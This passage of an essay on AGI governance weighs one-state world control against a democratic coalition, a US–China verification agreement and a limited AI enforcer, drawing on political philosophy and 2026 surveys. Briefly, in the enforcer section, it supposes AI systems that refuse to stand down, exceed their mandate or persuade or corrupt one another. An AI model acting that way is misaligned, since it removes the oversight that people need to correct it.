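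Forethought argues, mainly on the basis of results, that a coalition of democracies could govern the first AGI project almost as well as a body representing the whole world. Going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten, so the first step adds far more moral diversity. Most of the beings who matter morally, such as future people, animals and digital minds, would have no vote in either case. Forethought may be right about diversity, but its argument doesn't address the exclusion of billions of living people. When women couldn't vote, children and future generations couldn't either, and that didn't justify excluding women.

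Many people seem to value democracy for its results. The Democracy Perception Index, an annual survey by the Alliance of Democracies Foundation and the research firm Nira Data, asked people in 2026 what the main purpose of democracy was. According to The Living Library, better living standards and well-being came first in 62 per cent of the countries surveyed, and freely choosing the government in only 10 per cent. But people who want their own elected government to improve their living standards may not want a foreign government to do it.

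### Consent

On the most demanding view, a government may rule only those who have agreed to it. A single state that controlled the world would fail this test, but so does nearly every existing government, since most people live in the state they were born in and were never asked to consent. John Locke argued that people consent tacitly by staying and using the roads. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language cannot really choose to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who does not consent to the captain's orders merely by not jumping into the sea.

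If legitimate rule required everyone's actual consent, the objection that people had not consented would count against Denmark as much as against a world empire. A more plausible version of the objection requires only that people have some way to refuse. Danes can vote out their government or move to Sweden. Scots could have left the United Kingdom in 2014, but voted by 55 to 45 per cent to stay. If one state controlled the world, a Kenyan could not vote out its government, join others in seceding from it, or move beyond its control.

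Forethought points out that governments have far more legitimacy than companies when they exercise political power. That is true within their own countries, but an American government agency has no more of a mandate from Kenyans than an American company has.

The ruling state could ask the world for permission in a referendum. An honest majority in favour would greatly weaken the objection, though the decision would also bind people not yet born, who could never reverse it. A vote in favour is weak evidence of consent, however, if the government can punish people for voting against it. The official result of Crimea's referendum in March 2014 was 97 per cent for joining Russia, but Russian troops already controlled the peninsula.

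Contentment, too, is weak evidence of consent. The Democracy Perception Index asks people to rate their own country's elections, courts and freedom of speech. Aris (2026) reports in *Global democracy perception of US collapses* that Chinese respondents gave their country a clearly positive rating, while French respondents put theirs in the lowest tier. A commentator quoted in the article argues that fear does not explain the Chinese score, since Russians and Belarusians also live under authoritarian governments and rate them badly. That is a fair point about fear, but people who have seldom been able to read criticism of their government may be content with it without having had a real chance to reject it. According to the index's own report, the index measures public perception and cannot replace expert assessments of rights and freedoms.

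### Domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if he goes years without receiving an order he dislikes, because the master could interfere whenever he wanted. Someone is dominated, in Pettit's sense, if another person or government can interfere in their choices at will and they have no control over that interference, even if it never happens.

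The American colonists made a similar complaint. In 1766 the British Parliament repealed the unpopular Stamp Act but declared that it could make laws for the colonies "in all cases whatsoever", so it kept the power to tax them. Joseph Priestley, an English supporter of the colonists, argued that a Parliament able to make them pay one penny could make them pay their last. If the United States controlled the world, other countries would have the same grievance against it that Americans once had against Britain.

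Domination also changes behaviour in ways that are hard to see from outside. A prime minister may drop a speech about human rights because she fears a tariff, even though no one has threatened her or interfered. If every government depended on the United States or China, outsiders might see few open conflicts and wrongly conclude that the governments were satisfied.

Critics of Pettit, including the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is. Your neighbours could band together and lock you in a cellar, but you are not their slave, because they almost certainly won't. On their view, if a world ruler were just as unlikely to interfere, its subjects would be nearly as free as people without a ruler. Pettit replies that this would let people make themselves free by flattery, since a slave who charms his master makes interference less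 likely.

Pettit's reply is convincing about flattery, but the neighbours' power seems acceptable because they know the police would stop them from abusing it. Domination therefore depends largely on whether anyone else can restrain the powerful. A state's own courts can sometimes restrain it on behalf of foreigners. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention, although Congress had passed a law to prevent this. Foreigners under an American singleton might have similar protection, but they would have no part in choosing the judges or the politicians who appoint them. Foreigners under a Chinese singleton would have less protection, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

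Domination may still be better than some alternatives. Someone who thinks rivalry is likely to end in nuclear war could reasonably prefer a dominated life to a high chance of death. On Pettit's argument, they would be giving up freedom even if the ruler were kind.

### National self-determination

In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared that all peoples have the right to self-determination. It added that a lack of political, economic or educational preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. No country voted against the declaration, though the United States, Britain and seven others abstained. Its supporters rejected the argument that good government could justify colonial rule. In their view, Ghanaians were entitled to govern Ghana even if they governed it worse than the British had.

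The right to self-determination belongs to peoples, but nobody has a good way to decide which groups qualify. Catalans, Tibetans and Kurds consider themselves peoples, but the governments that rule them refuse them independence. The right can also protect a dictator, who may dismiss objections to how he treats his citizens as foreign interference. Uyghurs in Xinjiang, for example, gain nothing from China's independence from the United States.

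Supporters of a singleton could reply that one state can control the world's weapons and let nations run everything else. Finland had an arrangement like this after Russia conquered it in 1809. The tsar let the Finns keep their own laws, religion and administration, and later they had their own currency. In 1899 Nicholas II claimed the power to pass laws for Finland without the consent of its parliament, and Russification followed. The Finns' self-government had depended on the tsar's permission, and they could not stop him from withdrawing it. They became independent in 1917 only because the Russian empire collapsed, and a singleton would try to prevent its own collapse.

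Some evidence suggests that people take self-determination seriously even when it goes against their own country. Aris reports that in the 2026 index, respondents in 85 of 98 countries leaned towards Greenland and Denmark in their dispute with the United States over the island, and respondents in only two leaned towards the United States. Americans leaned against their own government by 12 points. Dislike of President Trump probably explains part of this, so it would be useful to know how people in China answer similar questions about Taiwan or Tibet.

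### Kant's warning

Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that humanity needed a single monarch to keep the peace, and that this monarch would be just because he would have nothing left to covet. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred many separate states, even at some risk of war, to a universal monarchy created by one power absorbing the others. He thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", destroy what was good in people, and finally collapse into anarchy.

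Kant thought that reason pointed towards a world republic, but he recommended a voluntary federation to prevent war because he thought states would not accept a republic. Ghassim and Pauli (2024) say in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* that his views are more complex than the people who quote him often suggest. They also cite the philosopher Robert Goodin, who considers warnings like Kant's about world government out of date because nobody now proposes a unitary government ruling the whole world. That may be a fair defence of federalists, but it does not apply to control of the world by one state, which is much closer to what Kant had in mind.

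Kant expected a world despotism to collapse eventually into anarchy. When he was writing, a letter from London took months to reach Calcutta, so distant officials could ignore much of what their government wanted. AI officials could apply the same law everywhere at once. That would remove Kant's reason for expecting anarchy, so a despotism run by AI might not collapse.

### Powers that people did not choose

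A multipolar world also subjects most people to governments they never chose. Roughly a sixth of humanity lives in China, where nobody can vote the ruling party out. People in small countries have little influence over wars, interest rates or carbon emissions in large ones, and a nuclear war between the United States and China would kill people in India and Brazil who had no part in the conflict. If lack of consent makes control of the world by one state unacceptable, it seems to make the present system unacceptable too.

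Rivalry between great powers has not always protected the countries between them. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals in the eighteenth century, but they agreed to divide Poland among themselves in three stages. By 1795 Poland no longer existed as a state, and it did not regain independence until 1918.

Less drastic forms of outside power are common today. The index asked people in 97 countries whether the United States should have military bases on their territory. A clear plurality opposed bases in 86 of them and supported bases only in Puerto Rico, Poland, Israel and South Korea. Some of the governments that host bases are therefore overruling their own people, though voters in a democracy can elect a party that promises to close them. In 1991 the Philippine Senate voted not to renew the lease on the naval base at Subic Bay, and the Americans left the following year.

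So the reply succeeds against the claim that a multipolar world respects everybody's consent, but it is less successful as a defence of one-state rule. Poland regained its independence after all three empires that had divided it collapsed, and the Philippines could refuse the United States because American power had limits. Under a singleton, countries that now have some ability to refuse would become as powerless as the worst-placed countries, and the kinds of events that have allowed conquered countries to recover would no longer occur.

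### Countries without frontier AI

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Leicht counts 193 countries with no company developing frontier AI. He assumes that AI will keep improving quickly and that most of the gains will go to American developers. The other countries would still suffer harms, because criminals abroad could use AI against them and foreign factories could undercut theirs. But American officials would decide how much of the technology these countries received.

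Leicht gives examples from 2026. In April, Anthropic released its Mythos model to selected users, and the first list included no firms or governments outside the United States. When Anthropic wanted to expand the list, the US government intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power. The Trump administration later used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic, which in effect cut off the rest of the world from another model, Claude Fable 5.

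Leicht thinks even a two-month delay could compound, especially where AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading or in attacking and defending networks. No fixed level of ability is good enough there, because a bank's defences have to match whatever its attackers are using.

He does not expect the countries left behind to become poor by today's standards. Their citizens might be healthier and richer than now, even as exports such as Japanese machines and Milanese suits bought a shrinking share of what the leading economies produced. Eventually these countries would have nothing the leader needed and no say in what it did. Someone who judges by results might find this acceptable because everyone's life improves, but someone who worries about domination would not, because the leader could do as it liked with the other countries.

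Leicht warns these countries against closing their markets and building second-rate AI of their own, which no one would want to buy. He advises them to make themselves necessary. They could host American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the models running there, or strengthen their control of something scarce, such as Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory chips or German and Japanese manufacturing skill. He admits that this strategy means dependence and "geopolitical submission", and that no such position is permanent.

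The strategy depends on the United States needing other countries and being unable to take what it needs. Leicht thinks the United States would find it hard to break an agreement on data centres because it would lose computing power it had already paid for. A one-state singleton could break the agreement and keep the data centres. Once its robots could make lithography machines and memory chips, it would not need the Netherlands or South Korea. Forethought recommends that countries outside the leading project receive large benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty, partly because frightened outsiders might otherwise steal the technology or attack. But such promises are credible only while outsiders have some way to enforce them.

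Two leading states could leave other countries freer than one would, because a country refused by one could turn to the other. Suppose access to frontier AI is worth 80 to Brazil and costs either the United States or China 10 to provide. A single supplier can demand up to 80, in money or obedience, but competition between two should bring the demand down to about 10. The advantage shrinks if Brazil's banks and hospitals come to rely on American systems and switching to Chinese ones would cost 50. The United States can then demand up to 60 before Brazil would do better to switch.

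India benefited from competition between the Cold War blocs in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain each helped it build a steel plant. But when Hungary tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956, Soviet tanks crushed the uprising and the United States did not intervene. Rivalry between two leading states can also bring war to the countries they compete for, as it did to Korea, Vietnam and Angola.

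Having two leading powers helps a middle power only if it can deal with both, and a country under the military protection of one often can't. Both the United States and China badly want the advanced chipmaking machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Netherlands should have great bargaining power if it can offer them to either side, but under American pressure its government has not allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China. The Dutch could still change this policy and accept the consequences, which they could not do under a single ruler.

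### What the surveys found

Opinions of the United States have fallen sharply. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 42,151 adults in 36 countries, conducted between February and May. More people had a favourable view of China than of the United States in 25 of these countries, and the reverse was true in six (Pew Research Center, 2026). In the 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58 to 36 per cent, while the median for China rose from 32 to 46 per cent.

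Pew also found that, in the same 20 countries, a median of 31 per cent had confidence in Xi "to do the right thing regarding world affairs", compared with 21 per cent for Trump. Across 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75 per cent said that the United States interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, and 45 per cent said this of China. Across all 36 countries, however, a median of 39 per cent said that the United States respects its people's personal freedoms, compared with 26 per cent for China.

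The Democracy Perception Index also puts China ahead. It subtracts negative opinions of a country from positive ones, so scores can range from −100 to +100. The American score fell from +22 in 2024 to −16 in 2026, when China had +7 and Russia −11. According to ThePrint, these scores come from 46,600 people in 85 countries, not the full sample of about 94,000. Pew found that China became more popular between 2025 and 2026, but its index score fell from the +14 reported for 2025 in Alliance of Democracies' *Democracy Perception Index (DPI), a poll of over 110,000 people*.

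The United States and Israel went to war with Iran during Pew's survey period (Michigan Public, 2026), which probably affected the answers. Huang, in *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability. What Happened?*, thinks the results reflect American decline more than a surge in China's appeal. Liking a country is also very different from wanting it to rule. Switzerland was the best-liked country in the 2026 index, perhaps partly because it doesn't have a large army.

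Between 2017 and 2021, Ghassim and Pauli surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries about world government, mostly through online panels. They randomly divided respondents into groups and described a different version of world government to each. Some read only that it would be a world government. Others read that it would be democratic, with people "represented through free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation". A third version would have "the right and the power" to deal with global issues such as climate change and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else.

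| Version of world government | Support, each country counted equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details given | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

With each country weighted equally, either description alone raised support for a world government by nearly 20 points, and giving both raised it only slightly more. Many people apparently wanted some reassurance, and either description was enough. The version limited to global issues gave the government useful tasks as well as limiting its power, so the experiment cannot show whether people liked the tasks or the limit.

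Support was generally higher in populous, poor, weak and unfree countries. The version with both features had 82 per cent support in Egypt and 71 per cent in China, though more than half of the Chinese supporters chose only "somewhat support". Americans were the exception, with 55 per cent of those who answered opposing even this version and 70 per cent opposing the one without details. Almost a third of the American sample skipped the question. Americans may have been reluctant because they had the most to lose by sharing power, but their reluctance to accept a world government in which everyone votes makes it harder for them to justify one in which only Americans vote.

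A large minority of people would accept unchecked rule in their own country. Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) reports on a 2023 survey of more than 30,000 people in 24 countries. A median of 31 per cent said it would be good for their country to have military rule, "a strong leader" who "can make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts", or both. The share was 85 per cent in India and 8 per cent in Sweden, and The Independent gives 32 per cent for the United States and 37 per cent for Britain. The survey did not include China.

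Forethought argues that a global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarian rule, citing a figure of 64 per cent of people in a survey of 24 countries. This is more than twice Pew's median, but the median counts Sweden as heavily as India, so weighting Pew's results by population would raise the figure.

People who gave these answers may not want a dictator. When Pew asked an open question about how to improve democracy, hardly anyone suggested replacing it. Good Authority's *Autocracy or democracy?* describes research by Calvert Jones and Michael Cowan, who found that many people approve of both democracy and a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections.

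Careless answers can also distort comparisons between countries. The survey on eternal punishment, in which more Chinese than American respondents supported making some people suffer for ever, had 2,980 participants. The researchers removed those who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave impossible birth years or badly contradicted themselves, which left 1,084. A quarter of the Chinese respondents had appeared to think that at least 58 per cent of humanity deserved unbearable pain for ever, but among the Chinese respondents who remained, that figure fell to 10 per cent.

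A critic objected that if Chinese participants were less careful overall, even those who passed the checks may have been less careful than the Americans. The researchers answered that their main result hardly changes with or without the checks, partly because it counts only people who gave several consistent answers, which someone clicking at random would rarely do. This largely resolves the concern about random clicking, but a gap of a few points in one online survey is still a poor reason to trust one country over another with the future.

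None of these surveys asked whether people would accept a government they could never remove. Opinions of the two countries also change much faster than a singleton would, so people who chose one of them as a permanent ruler could soon regret it. In 2023, 57 per cent of Canadians had a favourable view of the United States and 14 per cent had a favourable view of China. In 2026, the figures were 33 and 44 per cent.

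### Choosing without knowing your country

People often favour a powerful leader when the leader is on their side. Good Authority's *More Republicans now support “strong leaders” who “bend the rules”* (2026) describes surveys asking Americans whether it is good to have a strong leader who bends the rules to get things done. In 2023, under President Biden, more Democrats than Republicans said yes. By 2025, under President Trump, Republican support had risen. If a change of president can alter people's views about unchecked power at home, they have reason to doubt their views about unchecked power over other countries.

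You can check for this bias by asking whether you would accept one-state rule if you did not know which country you belonged to. John Rawls used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, to test principles of justice. He later imagined representatives of whole peoples behind such a veil, choosing rules for international relations. He also followed Kant in rejecting a world government.

Suppose that life under a singleton would be worth 90 to people in the ruling state and 50 to everyone else, while life in a multipolar world would be worth 70 to people in that state and 60 to everyone else. An American who knows her nationality would prefer an American singleton. If she didn't know her nationality and had a 4 per cent chance of being American, the singleton would be worth 0.04 × 90 + 0.96 × 50 = 51.6 to her, and the multipolar world would be worth 0.04 × 70 + 0.96 × 60 = 60.4. She should then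 accept the singleton only if it would be worth at least 59.2 to outsiders, nearly the 60 they would have in a multipolar world.

With the same ratings, a Chinese singleton also fails, scoring 56.8 against 61.7 for a multipolar world. But to pass, it would need to be worth only 55.9 to outsiders, because China has more people to share the benefits of ruling. It seems wrong that a larger nation should be entitled to treat foreigners worse. Rawls avoided such results by telling people to choose as if they might end up in the worst position. Under that rule, either singleton would have to be worth at least 60 to outsiders.

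Some singletons could pass the test. If rivalry carried a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that left everyone with 0, an outsider could expect only 0.8 × 60 = 48 from a multipolar world. The outsider would do better under a singleton worth 50, provided that nobody had to risk a war to create it. Passing the test would still not show that people had consented to the singleton, only that they would have agreed to it behind a veil.

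A person can also pass the test and still favour one side. The rule "The country with the freest elections and most independent courts should lead" names no country, but at present it favours the United States over China. Anyone who sincerely accepts it must also accept Chinese leadership if China became the freer of the two. Such a reversal is less far-fetched than it may seem. According to Schulman and colleagues, the share of Swedes who think that the American government respects its people's freedoms fell from 61 per cent in 2021 to 27 per cent in 2026. The rule can justify a lead that other countries could still overturn, but not permanent control, because the ruling state would keep its power even after the rule favoured another country.

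## Arrangements between one-state control and open rivalry

Governments could share control of advanced AI, or agree to limit it, without submitting to one state or leaving every power free to race. These arrangements differ in who makes decisions, who enforces them, and what each state can still decide for itself.

### A coalition of democracies

Because the first AGI project may end up ruling by default, Forethought would like a coalition of democratic governments to run it. The members would jointly control the project's board, each with a fixed share of the votes. They would agree at the start that the arrangement was temporary and would be renegotiated after a set number of years. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and assurances about their sovereignty, but authoritarian governments would get little formal power. Forethought holds these views weakly. It argues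 that the chance of the project becoming a world government makes these features more attractive, but doesn't claim that they are best overall.

The voting rules have to avoid two problems. If each country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If each person had one vote, a government could gain power by creating digital citizens, or by having robots raise children from artificial wombs. Giving each country a fixed voting weight would prevent this, but Forethought accepts that the weights could become very unfair as populations changed.

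Membership would matter as much as the voting formula. If votes were proportional to current population, the United States would have about 31 per cent in a coalition with the European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia. If India joined, the American share would fall to about 13 per cent and India alone would have a majority. To include India and still attract the United States, the coalition would probably have to base votes on something besides population, such as money or chips, or require more than a simple majority.

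Forethought's model for the temporary term is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Under its interim agreement of 1964, an American company held about 61 per cent of the votes. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited any member to 40 per cent. The precedent is encouraging, but the Americans needed other countries' ground stations and telephone traffic to make the system worthwhile, whereas a country that hosted a superintelligence might need nothing from its partners when the agreement was renegotiated. The temporary board could also make permanent decisions before its term ended.

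The other members would therefore need some physical control over the project, or an American president could send troops to its data centres and ignore the board. The members could build chips that ran only with digital keys from several governments. Giving every member a complete working copy of the AI would also protect them against a seizure, but any of them could then leave and race the others.

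The coalition's assurances to China would face the same commitment problem as promises from the United States alone.

### Eight orders of magnitude against one

Forethought's case for leaving out most of humanity relies on counting in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The step from one ruler to 100 million people is eight orders of magnitude, while the step from 800 million to all 8 billion is only one. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the choice of scale. In numbers of people, the first step gives a say to about 100 million and the second to another 7.2 billion. Counting in orders of magnitude also implies, strangely, that a dictator who shared power with nine friends would achieve as much as a coalition of 800 million that admitted the other 7.2 billion people.

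Such a scale can make sense for variety of ideas, because each person added is more likely than the last to repeat a view someone already holds. Suppose one person in a million has a valuable moral insight. A ruler picked at random almost certainly lacks it, but about 100 people in a random group of 100 million would have it. Adding everyone else would only bring in more people with the same insight. For variety of ideas, Forethought's conclusion may therefore be even stronger than its figures suggest.

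But the citizens of a coalition of democracies are not a random sample of humanity. A view common in Vietnam or Ethiopia might have hardly any supporters among them, and a view that only a hundred voters hold might never reach the board.

The scale is a poor measure of protection. A Vietnamese fisherman gains little protection from a Canadian who shares his opinions. He needs officials who lose their jobs if they harm him, so it matters whether he himself is included. Protection against a coup depends instead on how many independent bodies can stop one. Five governments that must all consent may give more protection than a hundred million voters who elect a single president. This supports Forethought's preference for several governments over one, but not its use of eight orders of magnitude to play down the exclusion of everyone else.

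### An agreement between the United States and China

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends an agreement called Plan A that would include China from the start. The group presents the plan as advice, not a prediction. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 describes the opening steps. Countries declare their computing hardware and stop training new models. After long negotiations, they resume training, but leading companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

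Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario, explains how the two sides could check each other. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track every new one from the factory. Sales records and electricity use would help them find existing chips, and the AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5 per cent of them. Those chips would then go to data centres that both sides could inspect. The monitoring equipment might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan.

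Both countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI was at about the level of the best human experts, and use it in heavily guarded data centres to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. Around 2040, if they were confident that the AI was reliable, they would give it the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of overthrowing the agreement. Human governments would continue to make policy.

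Each government would regulate its own companies and let others see what they were doing, without a single world regulator. But Washington and Beijing, which govern about a fifth of the world's people, would decide the limit on capabilities. Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries as observers with hardly any real vote, which would receive access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

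Plan A spreads power mainly by letting others catch up. If companies had to publish their methods and disclose the values they trained into their systems, no president or chief executive could easily build a uniquely powerful AI with secret loyalties. The governments would also limit economic growth to one doubling a year. Without a limit, if two economies started at the same size and one grew by 150 per cent a year while the other grew by 100 per cent, the first would be more than nine times as large as the second after ten years.

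Some chips would remain hidden. Suppose a country conceals 1.5 per cent of its chips, and researchers learn each year to do the same work with half as many. After six years, the hidden chips could do almost as much as all the country's chips could when the agreement began (0.015 × 2^6 = 0.96). If each halving took two years, this would take twelve years. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, but this depends on how fast algorithms improve.

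The plan tries to slow that improvement, but it would also make companies publish their methods, which anyone with hidden chips could then use. In a discussion of the plan with the AI Futures Project, one reader proposed restricting publication instead and placing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another reader answered that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient method, and either could secretly use it. Restricting publication might therefore keep such a method from terrorists, but not from the two governments that the agreement is meant to restrain.

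### If the agreement collapses

A pause could make a later race more dangerous, because companies would go on building data centres. Kokotajlo says a renewed race might start with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. To prevent this, Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes how the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, with chips that stopped working unless China kept sending encrypted permission. Chinese data centres would be in Canada. If either country broke the agreement, the other could destroy its computing power, but would expect to lose its own as well.

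Forethought points out that the danger of leaving this hardware behind depends on how dangerous the race would otherwise have been. A faster race could make things much worse if the original risk of disaster was 10 per cent, but not if it was already 99 per cent.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's own writers estimate about a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Suppose that all of that 48 per cent is collapse, and that a lasting agreement carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe.

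| Risk of racing now | Risk after a collapse | Overall risk with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.48 × 30 + 0.52 × 5 = 17% |
| 60% | 70% | 0.48 × 70 + 0.52 × 5 = 36% |

The agreement makes catastrophe more likely under the first set of invented numbers, but cuts the risk by well over a third under the second. Kokotajlo's view is far closer to the second set, since he thinks AI would more likely than not turn on us under present conditions. Even if governments adopt Plan A, he still puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent.

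Vulnerable data centres might also give each side a reason to act first. Friedman contrasts them with missile submarines, which can survive an attack and so need not fire at the first alarm. A government might seize or destroy the other side's data centres because of a false report that it was about to lose its own. Deterrence by sabotage has the same weakness, but under this arrangement both governments would at least have agreed beforehand on what counted as a violation.

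### Whether both sides would want the bargain

Friedman's main objection is that verifying compliance with an agreement cannot make a country want one. China would want access to American methods and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would least want to make. If the agreement preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

Suppose the United States and China have 100 units of future power and wealth to divide. The United States expects to get 70 by racing, and China expects 45. These add up to 115, so no division can satisfy both, however good the inspections are. But if both come to believe that racing has a 30 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing, racing is worth only 49 to the United States and 31.5 to China, or 80.5 together. Even an agreement that carried Kokotajlo's 15 per cent risk would leave an expected 85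 to divide, so both could gain.

So a bargain could exist if both governments feared the race enough, and inspections could then help them keep it. The AI Futures Project expects Chinese leaders to take superintelligence more seriously as the stakes become clearer. Friedman replies that they might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to inspectors in sensitive buildings. In the example, that would make the agreement worth less to China without changing the risk of racing. Governments can also use inspections to spy. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government.

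Friedman doubts that either state could do what the plan asks. An American president would have to deal with Congress, the courts and private owners of data centres, while China would have to report honestly on military-linked work. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would bargain for themselves. Much of the necessary monitoring technology does not exist yet, but in the scenario it goes from early prototypes to worldwide use in about three years.

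Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A describes how governments would watch and threaten each other but includes no procedures for making decisions. This gap is serious because the two sides would have to decide when to raise the limit on capabilities and whether an AI was safe enough to control nuclear weapons. If either side could refuse, a deadlock could last until one of them left the agreement. Kokotajlo compares the cooperation to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. But that alliance had a common enemy, and it broke down soon after victory.

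Rodriguez and Cox put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent, and Friedman puts it at 3 to 15 per cent. Friedman would begin with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections and common tests for the most dangerous capabilities. Kokotajlo has moved somewhat in this direction. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because slower American progress would leave Chinese companies less to copy.

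### A limited enforcer

Once AI systems controlled the nuclear weapons, Plan A would be close to limited enforcement, in which a single force has a monopoly on the most powerful weapons but leaves most governing to states. An army of AI systems would stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or more capable AI, and stop the major powers from invading one another.

The major powers could establish the enforcer by treaty. They might offer nuclear states a guarantee of sovereignty, and perhaps extra resources, in exchange for giving up their arsenals. If a state refused, the enforcer would have to defend everyone else against its weapons or disable them by force, perhaps with tiny drones that cut the wires in its missiles. One country could also create the enforcer after winning a war, but that would be a one-state singleton whose ruler had promised to be restrained.

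Supporters argue that keeping the peace is a much narrower task than designing a superintelligence and deciding what it should value. People might be able to trust many AI systems, each about as capable and well-meaning as a good human official, to keep the peace but not to do the larger task. Development could then stop for a long time, because no rival would be racing ahead. To avoid permanent stagnation, the rules might require development to restart after a century unless, say, 80 per cent of people voted against it.

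Such an enforcer would be hard to keep to its task. To stop the United States or China from leaving the treaty, it would have to be stronger than either, and nobody outside it could then stop it from going beyond that task. It would also be a singleton, much like the barely noticeable machine that Bostrom imagines. States would keep their self-government, as Finland did under the tsars, only as long as the enforcer, or whoever controlled it, respected the limits.

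The enforcer's task could also grow without anyone changing the rules. A laboratory that makes vaccines may be able to make biological weapons, and a factory that makes chips for cars may be able to make them for AI. The enforcer would have to watch both, and it might decide that it also had to watch the people who worked there, their messages and their politicians. In March 2011, for example, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. NATO's air strikes then helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and Russia and China, which had let the resolution pass, complained that NATO had gone far beyond it. They could at least block similar resolutions on Syria afterwards, but states under an enforcer they could not resist would have no way to block its later interventions.

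Dividing enforcement among several systems might help. For example, different countries could build three separate systems, each with a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that would make it support an abuse of power and obstruct proper enforcement.

| Systems that must agree before the enforcer acts | Chance that it could abuse its power | Chance that it would fail to enforce the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 14% | 0.01% |
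| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring two of the three countries' systems to agree protects well against both failures, but only if the systems' flaws are independent. The flaws might not be independent if the countries trained their systems by similar methods, or if one system could persuade or corrupt the others.

Somebody must also be able to change the instructions. If every major power had to agree to a change, no single government could turn the enforcer against the rest, but any of them could block the correction of a mistake. If a majority could make changes, it could turn the enforcer against the minority. The safest version would probably do very little, need several systems to agree before it used force, and lose its powers on a fixed date unless the states renewed them. That date would protect people only if the enforcer could not refuse to stand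 down.

### How the arrangements compare

The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that each arrangement comes about roughly as its supporters intend.

| Arrangement | War | Lock-in | Loss of control over AI | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-state singleton | High risk during the attempt, low after success | High, because nobody outside can correct the ruler | High during the race, though the winner could slow down afterwards | Very low outside the ruling state |
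| Coalition of democracies | Low risk between members, but outsiders may attack | Medium if members can restrain one another | Medium, because a pooled lead allows some delay | Fair among members, low elsewhere |
| US–China agreement | Low while it holds, high if it collapses | Low at first, higher once AI controls the weapons | Lower during the pause, but possibly higher after a collapse | Low in countries with hardly any vote |
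| Limited enforcement | Low if every nuclear power joins, high if some must be forced | High for the enforcer's own rules, lower for other matters | Depends on trusting AI early with overwhelming force | Fair if states join freely, low if they are forced |
| Open rivalry | A continuing risk | Low for the world as a whole, though single states may lock in tyranny | High if nobody can afford to slow down | States keep their independence, but many people cannot choose their rulers |

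A coalition in which no member can seize the project does at least as well as a one-state singleton in every column. Someone who wants the peace a singleton might bring therefore has reason to try for a shared singleton first. The usual objection is that sharing takes time and a rival might win meanwhile. This objection is weaker if the coalition already includes most of the companies that can make advanced chips.

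It is less clear whether the shared arrangements are better than open rivalry. Each could reduce the risk of losing control over AI, but a failed attempt could leave the world with more computing power and less trust than before. An agreement that both sides can leave gradually, with time to negotiate before either loses the agreement's protection, would reduce that danger.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

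American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) recount in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should always control nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume government talks, which led to the dialogue and incident channel of September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans call the subject "super intelligence". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

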